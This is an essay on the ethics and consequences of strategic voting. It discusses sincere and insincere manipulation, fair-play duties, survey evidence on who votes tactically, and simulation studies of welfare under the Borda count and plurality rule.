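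This verdict seems right, and the budget analogy partly supports it. A voter has a reason to pass over an option she cannot have. But the B supporters could easily have had A. They ranked it last because it was too likely to win, and they promoted C, which had no chance of winning.

Despite the analogy, a compromising ballot is still an inaccurate report. On a ranked ballot, a C supporter who puts B first states that she prefers B to C, which is as false as a burier's claim to prefer C to A. Someone who holds the report account should therefore object to both. In Dowding and van Hees's sense, a "sincere" voter openly supports the result she is trying to bring about, which is a standard for choices rather than reports.

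### Rules that leave a sincere route open

A voting rule is *immune to insincere manipulation* if every group that can manipulate the result can also do so sincerely. Dowding and van Hees proved that a rule has this property exactly when it is *top-monotonic*, meaning that a winning option still wins after some voters change their ballots, as long as each changed ballot leaves it in first place.

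Suppose the rule is top-monotonic and the best result a group can get by misreporting is a win for B. If the members instead submit their actual rankings with B moved to the top, B still wins, because every ballot that has changed now ranks B first. The group therefore has a sincere way to get what it wanted. Now suppose the rule is not top-monotonic. Then in some situation an option wins, but loses if one voter replaces her ballot with another that ranks it first. Suppose the second ballot is her actual ranking. Her favourite then loses if she submits that ranking and wins if she submits the first ballot. She has no sincere way to make it win, because it is already first in her actual ranking and moving it to the top changes nothing.

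Plurality rule is top-monotonic if ties are treated sensibly, because moving the winner to the top of a ballot can only add to its votes and take votes from its rivals. The rule in the four-voter example is plurality rule with an odd tie-break, which makes it fail top-monotonicity. It would pass if a fixed order decided between the tied options. Dowding and van Hees also mention a quota rule, which keeps the status quo unless another option receives some minimum number of first places.

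The burial case shows that the Borda count is not top-monotonic. B wins when its two supporters rank B over C over A. If they switch to B over A over C, B is still first on both ballots, but A wins.

The Hare method, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes in each round, fails in a more surprising way, because voters can sometimes elect their favourite only by ranking it second. Suppose 17 people vote. Eight rank A over B over C, five rank C over A over B, and four rank B over C over A. B is eliminated first, its four votes pass to C, and C beats A by 9 to 8. If two of A's supporters instead rank B first and A second, the first count is 6 for A, 6 for B and 5 for C. C is then eliminated, its votes pass to A, and A wins by 11 to 6.

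Someone who worries only about sincerity should therefore prefer plurality rule to the Hare method, the opposite of their order in Green-Armytage's simulations. Laiho discusses Wollesen's (2025) argument that a measure of a rule's manipulability should reflect why manipulation is bad, and this comparison supports that argument. If manipulation is bad because it is dishonest, the measure should not count compromising, and plurality's main weakness disappears from its score.

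Dowding and van Hees accept the consequence, and say that for anyone who cares only about sincerity their theorem is a strong argument for plurality rule. Their 2008 paper in the *British Journal of Political Science* keeps both the distinction and the claim that a familiar class of rules is immune. The theorem is correct, but it is only a modest recommendation for plurality rule. Voters name just one candidate on a plurality ballot, so they cannot bury a rival and can misstate little about their preferences. The theorem also does not answer the complaint that manipulation makes voting less transparent, which Dowding and van Hees treat separately.

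Immunity also guarantees only that a sincere route exists, not that voters will take it. A voter who misjudges the race may abandon a favourite who could have won. The guarantee also does not carry over when a group combines two plurality votes, as in a primary followed by a general election. In 1992 Mitt Romney, who later became the Republican presidential nominee, voted for Paul Tsongas in the Massachusetts Democratic primary. He explained that when the Republicans had no real contest, he would vote for the Democrat he thought would be the weakest opponent. Holbo (2016), in *The Ethics of Non-strategic Voting (That Looks Like Strategic Voting)*, quotes this story from a book by Russell Muirhead. The story continues in 2012, when Rick Santorum urged Michigan Democrats to vote for him in the Republican primary and Romney called it "a terrible dirty trick".

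Some grounds for that complaint would remain even if the vote had been sincere. Holbo imagines a Democrat, Mary, who votes for John Kasich in the Republican primary because she thinks he is the best Republican running, although he would be harder for her own candidate to beat. Her friend Ann still calls this a dirty trick because she thinks Republicans should decide their own nomination. Mary's ballot is sincere, so Ann cannot be accusing her of lying. Ann's objection is about who is entitled to take part.

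### Whether strategy has to harm a majority

Borda's critics might object to burying less because it is dishonest than because it lets a minority get its way. MacIntyre (2002), in *|n| cheers for democracy*, defended strategic voting against both charges. MacIntyre examined a series of supposedly dishonest votes and rejected the accusation in all but one. MacIntyre also argued that in every case the effects of misrepresentation "need never harm any majority" and may even benefit one, and concluded that democracy demands strategy.

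The compromise case supports the point about benefits, since 52 of the 100 voters prefer B, the strategic winner, to A. *Vote with your head* similarly warns against procedures designed always to elect the sincere winner, who may not be worth protecting.

MacIntyre's claim survives the burial case, even though two voters there bury A, B wins, and the three who prefer A lose. The three can bury B in return by ranking A over C over B. A then gets 6 points, C gets 5 and B gets 4, so A wins. The word "need" in the claim matters here, because the minority's tactic harms the majority only if the majority does not respond in this way.

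How reassuring this is depends on what the majority knows. Suppose 100 people use the Borda count with three options, giving two points to their first choice and one to their second, and 55 of them put A first. A gets at least 110 of the 300 points, which leaves at most 190 for B and C together. The other 45 voters can give neither B nor C more than 90. If the 55 know how the others will vote, they can therefore divide their second places so that neither B nor C gets more than 95, and A wins.

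If they do not know how the other 45 will vote, they may fail. At least 28 of them must rank the same rival second, however they divide their second places. If the other 45 all rank that rival first and A last, the rival gets at least 118 points and A gets 110. A majority of this size can always counter a tactic it has seen, but it cannot protect itself in advance against every tactic it might face.

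Retaliation can also go wrong. In the earlier example with two A supporters, two B supporters and one C supporter, both pairs buried each other's candidate and elected C, whom four of the five liked least, though they could have avoided this. MacIntyre's claim is correct about what a well-informed and well-organised majority can prevent, but most people would want a stronger assurance about an actual election.

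It is also a weak answer to Borda. The three A supporters defend themselves by burying, which is insincere by Dowding and van Hees's definition. If they refuse on principle, they lose. Laiho notes the uncomfortable implication that where strategic voting helps, a voting rule in effect penalises honesty. Borda's restriction to honest men would solve the problem only if all voters could rely on each other to be honest.

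### Deliberation as a source of honesty

Some theorists have hoped that public discussion could supply that assurance. Miller (1992) argued that deliberative democracy, in which citizens discuss an issue openly to reach an agreed judgement, is less vulnerable to strategic voting than a system that merely adds up preferences. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, also held that deliberation can promote the conditions for meaningful democratic decisions. Part of their case, as Laiho summarises it, is that discussion discourages insincerity, because people who deal with one another repeatedly have a lot to lose if the others expose them as liars.

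This is a sensible argument, and it also repairs the first premise of the sincerity argument, because people who discuss a decision do assert their preferences. If a committee member says that she prefers A to C and then openly ranks C above A, her colleagues can fairly ask which was true. A secret ballot would hide the discrepancy from them, and in a large electorate few people would have heard what she said beforehand. The argument works best for small groups that vote openly and expect to meet again.

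Laiho also reports a reply by Nurmi (2023), who doubts the idealised picture of discussion and adds that honest discussion may make manipulation easier. A manipulator needs to know how others will vote, and she can learn this from sincere deliberation. In the compromise case, the six C supporters might at first think C has a chance. Once all 100 voters truthfully declare their rankings, everyone knows that A leads B by 48 to 46, and the C supporters know that three of them can elect B.

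The threat of exposure would not stop voters who compromise. They can announce that they like C best and are voting for B, and nobody could call them liars. But B's supporters in the burial case would have to rank C above A in front of people who had just heard them say the opposite. If Dryzek and List are right about the consequences of being caught, then deliberation discourages burying but has little effect on compromising. Nurmi is right that deliberation does not make voting strategy-proof, but someone who cares about sincerity in Dowding and van Hees's sense may not mind.

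In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) studied committees that debate before they vote. They argued that members will share all their information only if they are uncertain about one another's preferences. If so, declaring preferences honestly at the start may give some members a reason to withhold relevant facts.

List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, separates deliberative procedures from deliberative behaviour. A group can adopt the procedure of talking before it votes, but its members' behaviour in that discussion may be truthful or manipulative. List also discusses Deliberative Polls, in which 130 to 350 randomly chosen people receive balanced briefing materials and spend a weekend in discussion. The participants tend to change some of their opinions and become better informed, but they do not normally agree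 unanimously, so such a group would still have to vote.

Miller suggested that discussion might also help even if no one fears exposure, because it tends to arrange people's preferences along a single dimension, such as from low to high spending. This can remove the incentive to vote strategically, but only under a suitable rule. In both the compromise case and the burial case, preferences already lie along one dimension, with B between A and C, yet voters can still gain by voting strategically because the first group uses plurality rule and the second uses the Borda count. If the groups chose the middle voter's favourite instead, B would win the first case and A the second, and no voter in either could gain by misstating her ranking.

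## Whether strategic voting is unfair to other voters

On the ballots-cast view, B's victory in the burial case is the group's will, and the two voters who buried A did not distort it. The three A supporters may still feel cheated, because they ranked the options sincerely and lost to a minority that did not. A proceduralist who shares their resentment has to explain how the two voters wronged them other than by lying.

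Satterthwaite, of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, offered some material for an explanation in his 1973 doctoral thesis. Dowding and van Hees could find no other writer who had considered what might be morally wrong with manipulation without treating it as dishonesty. Satterthwaite raised five objections:

- *Unequal skill.* Voters who understand the strategic possibilities gain an advantage over voters who do not.
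- *Wasted effort.* People who want to vote strategically must spend time finding out what others prefer.
- *Hidden preferences of voters.* People have a reason to conceal what they want, so that others cannot plan around it.
- *Hidden preferences of representatives.* A legislator's voting record becomes a poor guide to what she supports.
- *Randomness.* Results depend partly on voters' guesses about one another, which makes them hard to predict.

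Dowding and van Hees accept that all this can happen. They argue that the fault lies in unequal information, not in strategic voting, and that the chance to gain by voting strategically gives people a reason to learn about each other.

### Effort, secrecy and chance

Wasted effort harms strategic voters as well as everyone else. Łyżwa (2022), in *Ethics of Strategic Voting in Popular Elections*, compares it to the overuse of a common resource. Everyone would be better off if nobody spent effort on manipulation, but each voter does better by manipulating. Łyżwa nevertheless thinks the effort is worthwhile in politics, where learning what others want is part of public debate. Satterthwaite worried that committee members would work on their tactics instead of the content of the decision. Dowding and van Hees, who agree with Łyżwa, reply that finding out what colleagues think, and why, is part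 of working out the content. They accuse Satterthwaite of reducing democracy to a counting device.

That may be true of a committee, but it is less convincing for an election. A C supporter in the compromise case needs to know that A has 48 supporters and B has 46, but not why anybody supports either of them.

Dowding and van Hees consider the objection that voters may hide their preferences. They imagine Bush supporters in 2000 who pretend to favour Al Gore so that Ralph Nader's supporters think Gore is safe and vote for Nader. They reply that such pretence can work even in a two-candidate race, because some of Gore's supporters may stay at home if his victory looks certain. They add that the risk of deceit encourages people to find out more about each other. This is an odd defence of deceit, since harmful acts such as burglary also encourage people to learn how to protect themselves.

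The objection about representatives applies when, for example, a legislator who opposes a school-funding bill votes to add a clause she also dislikes because it will make the bill fail. Her record then misleadingly shows support for the clause. Dowding and van Hees answer that constituents mainly need to know how she votes and how she defends their interests, and that they can judge her reasons from what she says. Łyżwa adds that legislators today are supposed to represent people beyond their own voters, including children and future generations, so they need not copy their voters' preferences. But a legislator who is free to depart from those preferences should still explain her choices, and a misleading record makes her explanation harder to check. Her constituents, rather than the colleagues she outvoted, have a grievance, which she can partly address by explaining her vote.

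Dowding and van Hees consider randomness perhaps the strongest of the five objections. Satterthwaite had in mind voters who miscalculate, like the two pairs of Borda voters who buried each other's candidates and elected C. Dowding and van Hees reply that the harder a result is to predict, the more reason people have to study the situation. This is their weakest answer because it is meant to cover votes that have no stable outcome, and further study may not make those predictable.

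Unpredictability is not unfair in itself. If everyone guesses equally badly, the mistakes could favour anyone. They systematically favour some voters only if those voters guess better than the rest, so the complaint that unpredictability is unfair depends on the objection about unequal skill.

### Who votes strategically

Dowding and van Hees ask whether anyone would prefer voters not to understand the voting rule, their own full rankings or what other people want. If nobody would, people should welcome a system that rewards voters for learning these things.

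One response is that learning takes time and money, and some people have more of both. The benefit of learning also depends partly on how much other voters learn. In the burial case, B's supporters win only because A's supporters don't respond. If both sides studied the Borda count equally well, B's supporters would gain nothing from it.

In *Who votes more strategically?*, Eggers and Vivyan (2019) measured how unequal British voters are in their skill at strategic voting. They used British Election Study internet surveys from the 2005, 2010 and 2015 general elections, with a total of 24,923 respondents. Respondents had rated the parties from 0 to 10, and Eggers and Vivyan treated each rating as a measure of how much the respondent wanted that party's candidate to win. They then used the constituency results and the typical size of forecasting errors to estimate the chance of a tie for first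 place between each pair of candidates.

A voter's ratings and the chances of a tie determine her *tactical incentive*, which is how much she can expect to gain by casting her best insincere vote instead of voting for her favourite. In Oxford West and Abingdon in 2010, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats had about an 8 in 100,000 chance of tying. Consider a Green supporter there who rated both the Greens and the Liberal Democrats at 10 and the Conservatives at 0. Voting Liberal Democrat instead of Green would raise her expected rating of the winner by about 0.0008 points. The gain from any single vote in a large electorate is similarly tiny.

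About a third of the respondents had a positive incentive to vote insincerely. Of these, 38.7 per cent cast their best insincere vote, compared with 3.5 per cent of the others. Eggers and Vivyan call the difference between the two rates *strategic responsiveness*. It was about 35 percentage points in the whole sample, and would be 100 in a group whose members always cast the vote that served them best in the current election.

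| Group | Cast best insincere vote when it would help | Cast it when it would not help | Strategic responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 32% | 3% | 28 points |
| 30 to 59 | 39% | 4% | 36 points |
| 60 and over | 41% | 3% | 38 points |
| Lowest third by income | 37% | 3% | 33 points |
| Middle third | 37% | 3% | 34 points |
| Highest third | 43% | 4% | 40 points |

(Because of rounding, the last column does not always equal the difference between the other two.)

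The gaps hardly changed when Eggers and Vivyan compared people with similar tactical incentives. The age gap was fairly stable across the three elections, while the income gap varied more. Education made little difference, but it may matter elsewhere. The Munk School (2021) reports a Canadian study by Peter Loewen in which better educated voters and richer voters tended to vote more strategically.

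The gaps between groups are real but modest. A voter can waste her vote only in some situations, so a 10-point gap in responsiveness between old and young means about 3.3 per cent more of the young waste their votes through poor strategy. For poor and rich voters, the figure is about 2.3 per cent. Differences in turnout are far larger. In 2015, young people were about 34 points more likely than old people to stay at home, and poor people about 14 points more likely than rich people. *Half of us* (2024), by the British think tank IPPR, found a similar pattern across constituencies, with turnout among registered voters at 67 per cent in the tenth with the most homeowners and 54 per cent in the tenth with the fewest.

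Unequal information does not obviously explain the gaps in strategic voting either. The differences by age and income remained when Eggers and Vivyan controlled for whether respondents had correctly predicted the local winner, how much they knew about politics and whether parties had contacted them. The age gap shrank substantially when they controlled for whether respondents thought people should vote for the party they like most even if it is unlikely to win, so younger voters may be less willing to abandon a favourite.

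Dowding and van Hees blame unequal information, and their critics reply that the rich can get information more easily. The survey evidence gives only limited support to their shared assumption that differences in information explain who votes strategically. Eggers and Vivyan point out that a young person who backs a small party to help it in later elections might have to give up influence over those elections to gain influence over the current one. Better information would not change that trade-off. They found no comparable explanation for the income gap, and their measures of knowledge were fairly rough, so information may still play some part in it.

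Tactical-voting websites may have changed who votes tactically since 2015. *Tactical voting*, by the consultancy Cicero Group, reported before the 2024 election that 38 per cent of people aged 18 to 24 said they would vote tactically, compared with 28 per cent of those over 65. It suggested that online campaigns might be one reason. These figures record what people said they would do, whereas Eggers and Vivyan measured what people did when a tactical vote would help them, so the two findings do not contradict each other. But a website that recommends a vote in each constituency lets people vote tactically with little effort. It also weakens Dowding and van Hees's case for welcoming strategy, because a voter who follows the recommendation need not learn much about the voting rule or her fellow citizens.

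Eggers and Vivyan conclude that their findings strengthen the argument for voting rules that reward strategy less. That seems right, but it doesn't show that people act unfairly when they vote strategically under the existing rules. Rich people also turn out more often than poor people, and hardly anyone thinks a rich person wrongs a poor one by voting.

### Whether some voters get two choices

Even equally skilled voters do not all have the same opportunities to vote strategically. In the 2000 US presidential election, Nader's supporters could vote for him or, since he had no real chance of winning, for Gore. Supporters of Bush and Gore had no useful alternative to voting for their favourite. Dowding and van Hees consider the objection that Nader's supporters had, in effect, two candidates. They reply that equality requires each person to have one vote, not to cast it for their favourite,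 so a Nader supporter who votes for Gore still uses only the one vote she has.

The compromise case supports this. Each of the three C supporters who switch adds one vote to B's total, just as each B supporter does. If the three had stayed with C, they would have had no influence on the choice between A and B, the only options with a realistic chance of winning. It would be odd to call them privileged, since they get only their second choice while B's supporters get their first.

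The Hare method would produce the same result openly, by eliminating C, transferring all six of C's ballots to B and electing B by 52 votes to 48. If that treats voters equally, it is hard to argue that C's supporters get an extra vote when they make the transfer themselves. The remaining difference is that the Hare method transfers ballots automatically, even for voters who have not looked at the polls.

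Dowding and van Hees go further and say that nobody can place conditions on how people use their one vote. In their view, a voter may even choose the candidate she likes least. *On the Moral Duties of Voters* (2024) rejects this freedom on the ground that voters exercise power over other people. However, it defends a duty to vote, tactically if need be, when voters have sufficient reason to believe they can help relieve injustice or suffering.

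In some votes, the organisers can clearly set conditions. A judge in a music competition has one vote, but nobody would accept "it's my vote" as an excuse for backing the worst performer. The principle that votes should count equally cannot explain what she has done wrong. It also cannot explain what is wrong with burying, if anything is, because under the Borda count every voter gives out the same set of points, whether or not her ranking is sincere.

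### Sincere voting as a shared restraint

A better explanation may come from the *principle of fair play*, which philosophers developed to explain why people might have a duty to obey the law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated it in 1955. He argued that when people restrict their own liberty for the sake of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls gave a fuller version in 1964. Simmons, in *Justification and Legitimacy*, quotes and examines both. Rawls's version has four premises and a conclusion:

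1. A group has a just scheme of cooperation that benefits its members, and the scheme works only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates.
2. Cooperating requires some sacrifice, or at least some restriction of one's liberty.
3. A person could share in the benefits without cooperating, provided that nearly all the others did their part.
4. She has accepted the benefits.
5. Therefore she has a duty to do her part.

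A *free-rider* takes the benefits of a cooperative scheme without making the sacrifice it requires. In voting, the scheme would be a practice of sincere voting, and the sacrifice would be giving up the chance to get a better result by voting strategically.

The Borda example in which two pairs of voters buried each other's candidates and elected C shows the benefit. Both pairs would have been better off with an understanding that nobody would bury. B's supporters do better still if they break the understanding while A's supporters keep it, because B then wins with 6 points, against 5 for A and 4 for C. A's supporters would then have a complaint that does not depend on any lie or on any claim about the group's real will.

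Simmons argues that some of Rawls's conditions are too strict. He imagines a community that bans watering lawns in the evening to preserve water pressure, although the pressure would hold if half the members watered. A member who waters her lawn does no damage, but Simmons thinks she still treats the others unfairly, because she breaks a ban that they are keeping. If he is right, a strategic voter cannot excuse herself by saying her ballot made no difference.

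Simmons keeps the requirement that a person must have accepted a benefit, not merely received it. If a mad doctor kidnaps someone and injects him with a drug that makes him stronger and cleverer, the victim benefits but has accepted nothing. Simmons also doubts that the whole scheme must be just. It may be enough that each person's share of the burdens matches her share of the benefits. Members of a minority that loses every vote might reasonably say they owe the majority little restraint.

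The principle leads to a different conclusion in the compromise case. A's 48 supporters and B's 46 supporters vote sincerely, which is also the best thing they can do for themselves. None of them has given up a tactical advantage for the sake of others, so the three C supporters who switch to B are not exploiting anyone's restraint. If anyone free-rides, it is the three who stay with C. They prefer B to A, and they get B while still voting for their favourite, because the other three switched.

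### Elections and judging panels

Most mass plurality elections are like the compromise case in this respect, and nobody expects voters to show restraint in them anyway. Election Analysis' *Tactical voting* describes how, before the 2024 British general election, one centre-left campaign group listed 451 constituencies where voters could remove the Conservatives. Another campaign group, Best for Britain, ran a public website on tactical voting. Its *2024 GE Impact Report* estimates that around five million people, or 17 per cent of voters, voted tactically. A campaign group has a reason to make such figures sound impressive, but an analysis of British Election Study data by Marta Miori and Jane Green, described in The Political Quarterly, also found tactical voting widespread among Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green supporters.

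Many people stay with a favourite with little chance of winning. Eggers and Vivyan found that only around half of respondents switched, even among those with the strongest incentives to do so. But people who stay with their favourite out of loyalty, or because they have misjudged the race, are not doing their part in an arrangement with other voters, so their choice does not oblige anyone else to do the same.

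Now suppose the five voters in the burial case are judges awarding a prize, and all five have agreed to the organisers' instruction to rank the candidates on merit. The judges benefit from helping to award a prize that people respect. The three who favour A could have protected A by putting B last, but they didn't because of the instruction. The two who bury A win only because the other three followed it. Those two wrong the other judges, and they may separately wrong A, who deserved better by the panel's own standards.

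The instruction also rules out compromising. A judge who ranks her second choice first because her favourite cannot win may be manipulating sincerely in Dowding and van Hees's sense, but she has stopped ranking on merit while her colleagues still do. Whether a tactic is unfair therefore depends more on what the voters have agreed to give up than on the form of the tactic.

In 1797 Joseph Isidoro Morales, thinking of elections on merit, complained that a few electors could keep out the most deserving candidate. His remedy, which Łyżwa quotes, was to adopt Borda's system and rely on other electors' disapproval if the vote was public, or on "pangs of conscience" if it was secret. The Borda count is a poor defence against burying. The appeal to conscience makes sense for electors whose job is to choose the best candidate, but it is much less clear why a Nader supporter should feel guilty about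 voting for Gore.

A judge's duty of fair play also depends on what the other judges do. If she discovers that most of them routinely bury strong rivals, she no longer takes advantage of their restraint by joining in. But she would still break her promise to the organisers and could still harm a deserving candidate.

Many committees fall somewhere between an election and a judging panel. Simmons sees no good reason why a cooperative scheme must have formal rules, so an unspoken convention of voting sincerely could create a duty. But members may honestly disagree about whether such a convention exists.

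### Deliberate losing at the 2012 Olympics

Sport has the same difficulty, and in one well-known case an explicit rule resolved it. At the 2012 London Olympics, four women's doubles badminton pairs had already qualified for the knockout stage before their last group matches. They had a reason to lose, because finishing second in the group could mean an easier route through the tournament. By finishing second, the Chinese pair Wang Xiaoli and Yu Yang, for example, would avoid the other Chinese pair until the final. Players served into the net and hit easy shots wide while the crowd booed. The next day the Badminton World Federation disqualified all eight players.

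Like strategic voters, the players did something that seemed to work against their aims because they expected it to bring a better result overall. They could argue that they were trying as hard as they could to win a medal, and that the organisers had chosen a format that rewarded losing. But the federation's code of conduct required players to use their best efforts to win a match, with no exception for matches they would be better off losing. Everyone had entered on those terms, and a pair that kept trying after qualifying risked the harder draw that the four pairs were trying to avoid.

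The federation did not have to show that the tactic had worked. It also disqualified the South Korean pair Ha Jung-eun and Kim Min-jung, who won the match they had apparently set out to lose. Without the rule, the case would have been harder to judge. Runners often slow down at the end of a heat once they are sure of qualifying, and few people call that cheating.

Łyżwa suggests that Satterthwaite's objection about wasted effort is stronger in sports tournaments, where fair play guides the judges, than in politics. The badminton case suggests that the agreed rules matter more than the type of activity. The rules allow runners to ease off, even in a sport, but forbid members of a prize panel to vote strategically.

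A best-efforts rule would be hard to enforce in a public election because nobody can tell whether a secret ballot is sincere, whereas spectators can see a player serve into the net. The federation also reduced the incentive to lose. For the 2016 Olympics, it introduced a second draw for pairs that finished second in their groups, so a pair could no longer choose its next opponents by losing.

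## Whether strategic voting makes results better or worse

Strategic voters might leave the group with a worse result even if they deceive and exploit nobody. In *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, Lehtinen (2007) argued that strategic voting usually improves results because it lets people show how strongly they care, which rankings omit.

In the burial case, three voters rank A over B over C, and two rank B over A over C. Suppose we score each voter's satisfaction with a result out of 10, and C scores 0 for everyone. In the first version, the three value A at 10 and B at 9, while the two value B at 10 and A at 0. In the second version, the three value A at 10 and B at 2, while the two value B at 10 and A at 8.

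| | If A wins | If B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Total satisfaction, first version | 30 | 47 |
| Total satisfaction, second version | 46 | 26 |
| Borda points on sincere ballots, both versions | 8 | 7 |

When the two voters bury A and elect B, they raise the total by 17 in the first version and lower it by 20 in the second. The sincere and strategic ballots are the same in both versions, so nobody could tell from the ballots which version had occurred.

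Lehtinen argues that voters who care more about stopping A are more likely to bury it. If the two voters are unsure how others will vote, burying A is risky because it might elect C. In the first version, they have almost nothing to lose, since A is hardly better for them than C. In the second, each would gain only 2 points if B won instead of A, but would lose at least 8 if C won.

Lehtinen expressed this in a formula. Let U1, U2 and U3 be a voter's satisfaction with her first, second and third choices, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let p12 be her estimate of the chance that her first choice will score higher than her second, and so on for the other pairs. Then:

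- her expected gain from burying her second choice is (1 − 2|p12 − ½|) × (U1 − U2), which is largest when she expects a close race between her top two;
- her expected loss is (1 − p13) × (1 − p23) × [p12(U1 − U3) + (1 − p12)(U2 − U3)], which depends on how likely her last choice is to win.

Suppose a B supporter buries A if the gain exceeds the loss by more than some threshold, say 0.25. She thinks that A and B are level and that each has a 70 per cent chance of outscoring C. The gain minus the loss is then about 0.96 in the first version and 0.12 in the second, so she buries A only in the first version, where doing so raises the total.

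The argument depends on her uncertainty. If she knows how everyone else will vote and that C has no chance, burying carries no risk, and even a small gain is reason enough to do it. She then votes the same way in both versions, and the strategic ballots carry very little information about how strongly anyone cares.

### Lehtinen's simulations

Lehtinen tested the idea on simulated Borda elections with three candidates and 201 voters, running each combination of assumptions 2,000 times. Each voter had a random ranking, random levels of satisfaction with the candidates, and a noisy estimate, like an opinion poll, of how the candidates would do on sincere ballots. Voters compromised or buried if they expected to gain enough by it. They did not account for other voters' strategies.

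The main measure was *utilitarian efficiency*, the percentage of elections won by the candidate who gives voters the highest total satisfaction. Strategic voting raised it in almost every set-up. The exception was when voters acted on any expected gain, however small, and the candidates differed little in how much people liked them as second choices. About 60 per cent of voters were strategic when there was no minimum expected gain. Lehtinen considered a minimum of 0.25 the most realistic setting, and it reduced the share to between 10 and 12 per cent.

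The improvement was greatest when some candidates were much more acceptable as second choices than others. Suppose people who rank x second like it nearly as much as their favourite, while people who rank y second can barely tolerate it. Then x will probably have the highest total. It will also gain many strategic votes and lose few, while y will gain few and lose many. Lehtinen calls this *counterbalancing*.

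The effect was larger under plurality rule, which *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting* (Lehtinen 2008) studied with 2,001 simulated voters. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka 2022) reports that strategic voting raised utilitarian efficiency under plurality from about 35 per cent to as much as 95. The lower figure is barely better than picking one of the three candidates at random. This makes sense when preferences differ strongly in intensity. The same candidate then always has the highest total utility, but sincere plurality ballots record only first preferences, and all three candidates are equally likely to have the most of those.

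The higher figure probably depends on favourable assumptions. In some of the plurality simulations, voters abandoned a favourite because they thought it had no chance, even if they hardly preferred their second choice to their third. Lehtinen found that such votes reduced efficiency, since they don't reflect how strongly voters feel. Results were much better when voters also knew something about how strongly others felt, and better still when they refused to switch to a candidate they barely preferred. Lehtinen defends the second assumption by noting that Nader still received votes in 2000 in places where the race between Bush and Gore was tight.

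Despite these gains, strategic voting made majority-preferred options win less often under the Borda count. In the first version of the burial case, for example, burying raises the total but defeats an option that three of the five voters prefer. Lehtinen also tested compromising and burying separately, using Dowding and van Hees's distinction between sincere and insincere manipulation. Compromising alone raised utilitarian efficiency in all the set-ups, but burying alone did so only when candidates differed greatly in how acceptable they were as second choices.

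The total can also rise because strategic voters make a mistake. Lehtinen (2007), in *The welfare consequences of strategic voting in two commonly used parliamentary agendas*, describes three voters who choose between x and y, and then between the winner and z. Two of them value y at 1, x at 0.9 and z at 0. The third values x at 1, z at 0.9 and y at 0. If all vote sincerely, y wins both rounds and the total is 2. But the first two think x has a 90 per cent chance of beating z and y only a 70 per cent chance, so they vote for x. It wins both rounds, and the total rises to 2.8. Yet y would have beaten z, so both would have done better by voting sincerely.

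Satterthwaite worried about this kind of miscalculation, which can just as easily do harm. In another of Lehtinen's examples, a voter wrongly believes her favourite will lose the second round, abandons it in the first, and lowers the total from 2 to 1.9. In the simulations of such votes, however, average satisfaction was higher when strategic voters had imperfect information than when they knew everything. Strategic voting may therefore benefit a group without making voters better at getting what they individually want.

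### Adding up different people's satisfaction

All these results require adding one person's satisfaction to another's. Arrow objected that nobody can observe satisfaction, so nobody can compare it between people. Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, replies that the comparison need not be accurate to evaluate voting rules, as long as it is the same for every rule. The agenda simulations give this reply some support. Strategic voting still raised average satisfaction when Lehtinen gave some groups of voters a wider range of satisfaction than others.

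The claim that a group should count intensity at all is harder to justify. Lehtinen discusses a case where one voter values x at 2 and y at ½, while two others value y at ½ and x at 0. Option x has the higher total, 2 to 1½, but Lehtinen accepts that many people would choose y. The proposed solution is to assume that people's scales are roughly similar, so that everyone counts about equally. That is a moral judgement about equality, as Lehtinen acknowledges, and people who care about equality could reasonably make a different one.

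Lehtinen argues that if intensities matter to individuals, they should also matter to the group. This doesn't follow, because someone can care deeply about an election and still think that people who care less are entitled to an equal say. In the first version of the burial case, such a person could admit that B would produce more satisfaction and still think that A should win.

### When only some voters are strategic

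Other studies have found that strategic voting does harm, but they made different assumptions about who votes strategically and what counts as a better result. *Bayesian Vote Manipulation* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2012) models a coalition that wants a particular candidate to win and has only partial, probabilistic knowledge of the other ballots. Everyone else votes sincerely, whatever the coalition does. In simulations of the Borda count using data from Dublin West, the coalition could have a high chance of changing the result, but Ianovski and colleagues report that the loss to the sincere voters never exceeded 5 per cent. The coalition is most likely to succeed when its candidate is already popular, so its success usually does little harm to other voters.

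Ianovski and colleagues modelled small panels in which one voter knows all the other ballots and everyone else votes sincerely. They tested 15 rules that award points by rank, a class that includes plurality and the Borda count. The strategic voter usually made the result worse. Plurality was one of the few rules under which she consistently improved the result, but it still generally performed worst of all the rules.

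Both studies measured how good a result was from voters' rankings, so neither could measure how strongly voters held their preferences. B's victory in the burial case makes the result worse, from 8 Borda points to 7, in both versions. By this measure, strategic voting can never improve the result of a Borda count, because the sincere winner has the most points by definition. It can improve the result under plurality, as in the compromise case, where the C supporters who switch to B replace an option worth 96 Borda points with one worth 146. Ianovski and colleagues also used two measures that give more weight to the least satisfied voters, but these too depended only on ranks.

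The effect of strategic voting can depend on who does it. Ianovski and colleagues describe a model by Chen and Yang (2002) of open primaries, in which voters from one party can help choose the other party's candidate, as Romney did in 1992. Results were worst when only these visiting voters were strategic and best when everyone was, because the host party's own voters then had a reason to choose a more moderate candidate. Lehtinen similarly warns that the benefits of strategic voting in agenda votes may shrink or disappear if only people with certain rankings vote strategically, though the Borda count was less sensitive to this. This matters in real elections because Eggers and Vivyan found that older and richer people in Britain respond more to strategic incentives, and those groups may also favour different candidates from other voters.

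Kavner and Xia (2021), whose work Laiho describes, let every voter respond to the others' ballots. Voters begin with sincere plurality ballots, and then one voter at a time may change her ballot to get a result she prefers. In the worst case, the loss in total satisfaction grows in proportion to the number of voters. But if every ranking is equally likely, total satisfaction rises on average. Brânzei and colleagues (2013) had found that the same process did almost no harm under plurality, but they judged each winner by its number of sincere first-place votes. A candidate can be only one vote behind on that measure and still be much worse for most voters.

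Eggers and Nowacki (2024), also described by Laiho, compared plurality with the Hare method when voters are uncertain about the result. Strategic voting had a larger effect on who won under plurality. It made results slightly better under plurality and slightly worse under the Hare method.

There is fairly good evidence that strategic voting improves results on average under plurality, since studies with quite different assumptions have found this. Whether it improves results under the Borda count depends much more on whether the intensity of voters' preferences should count and on how many people vote strategically.

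### What a measure of manipulability measures

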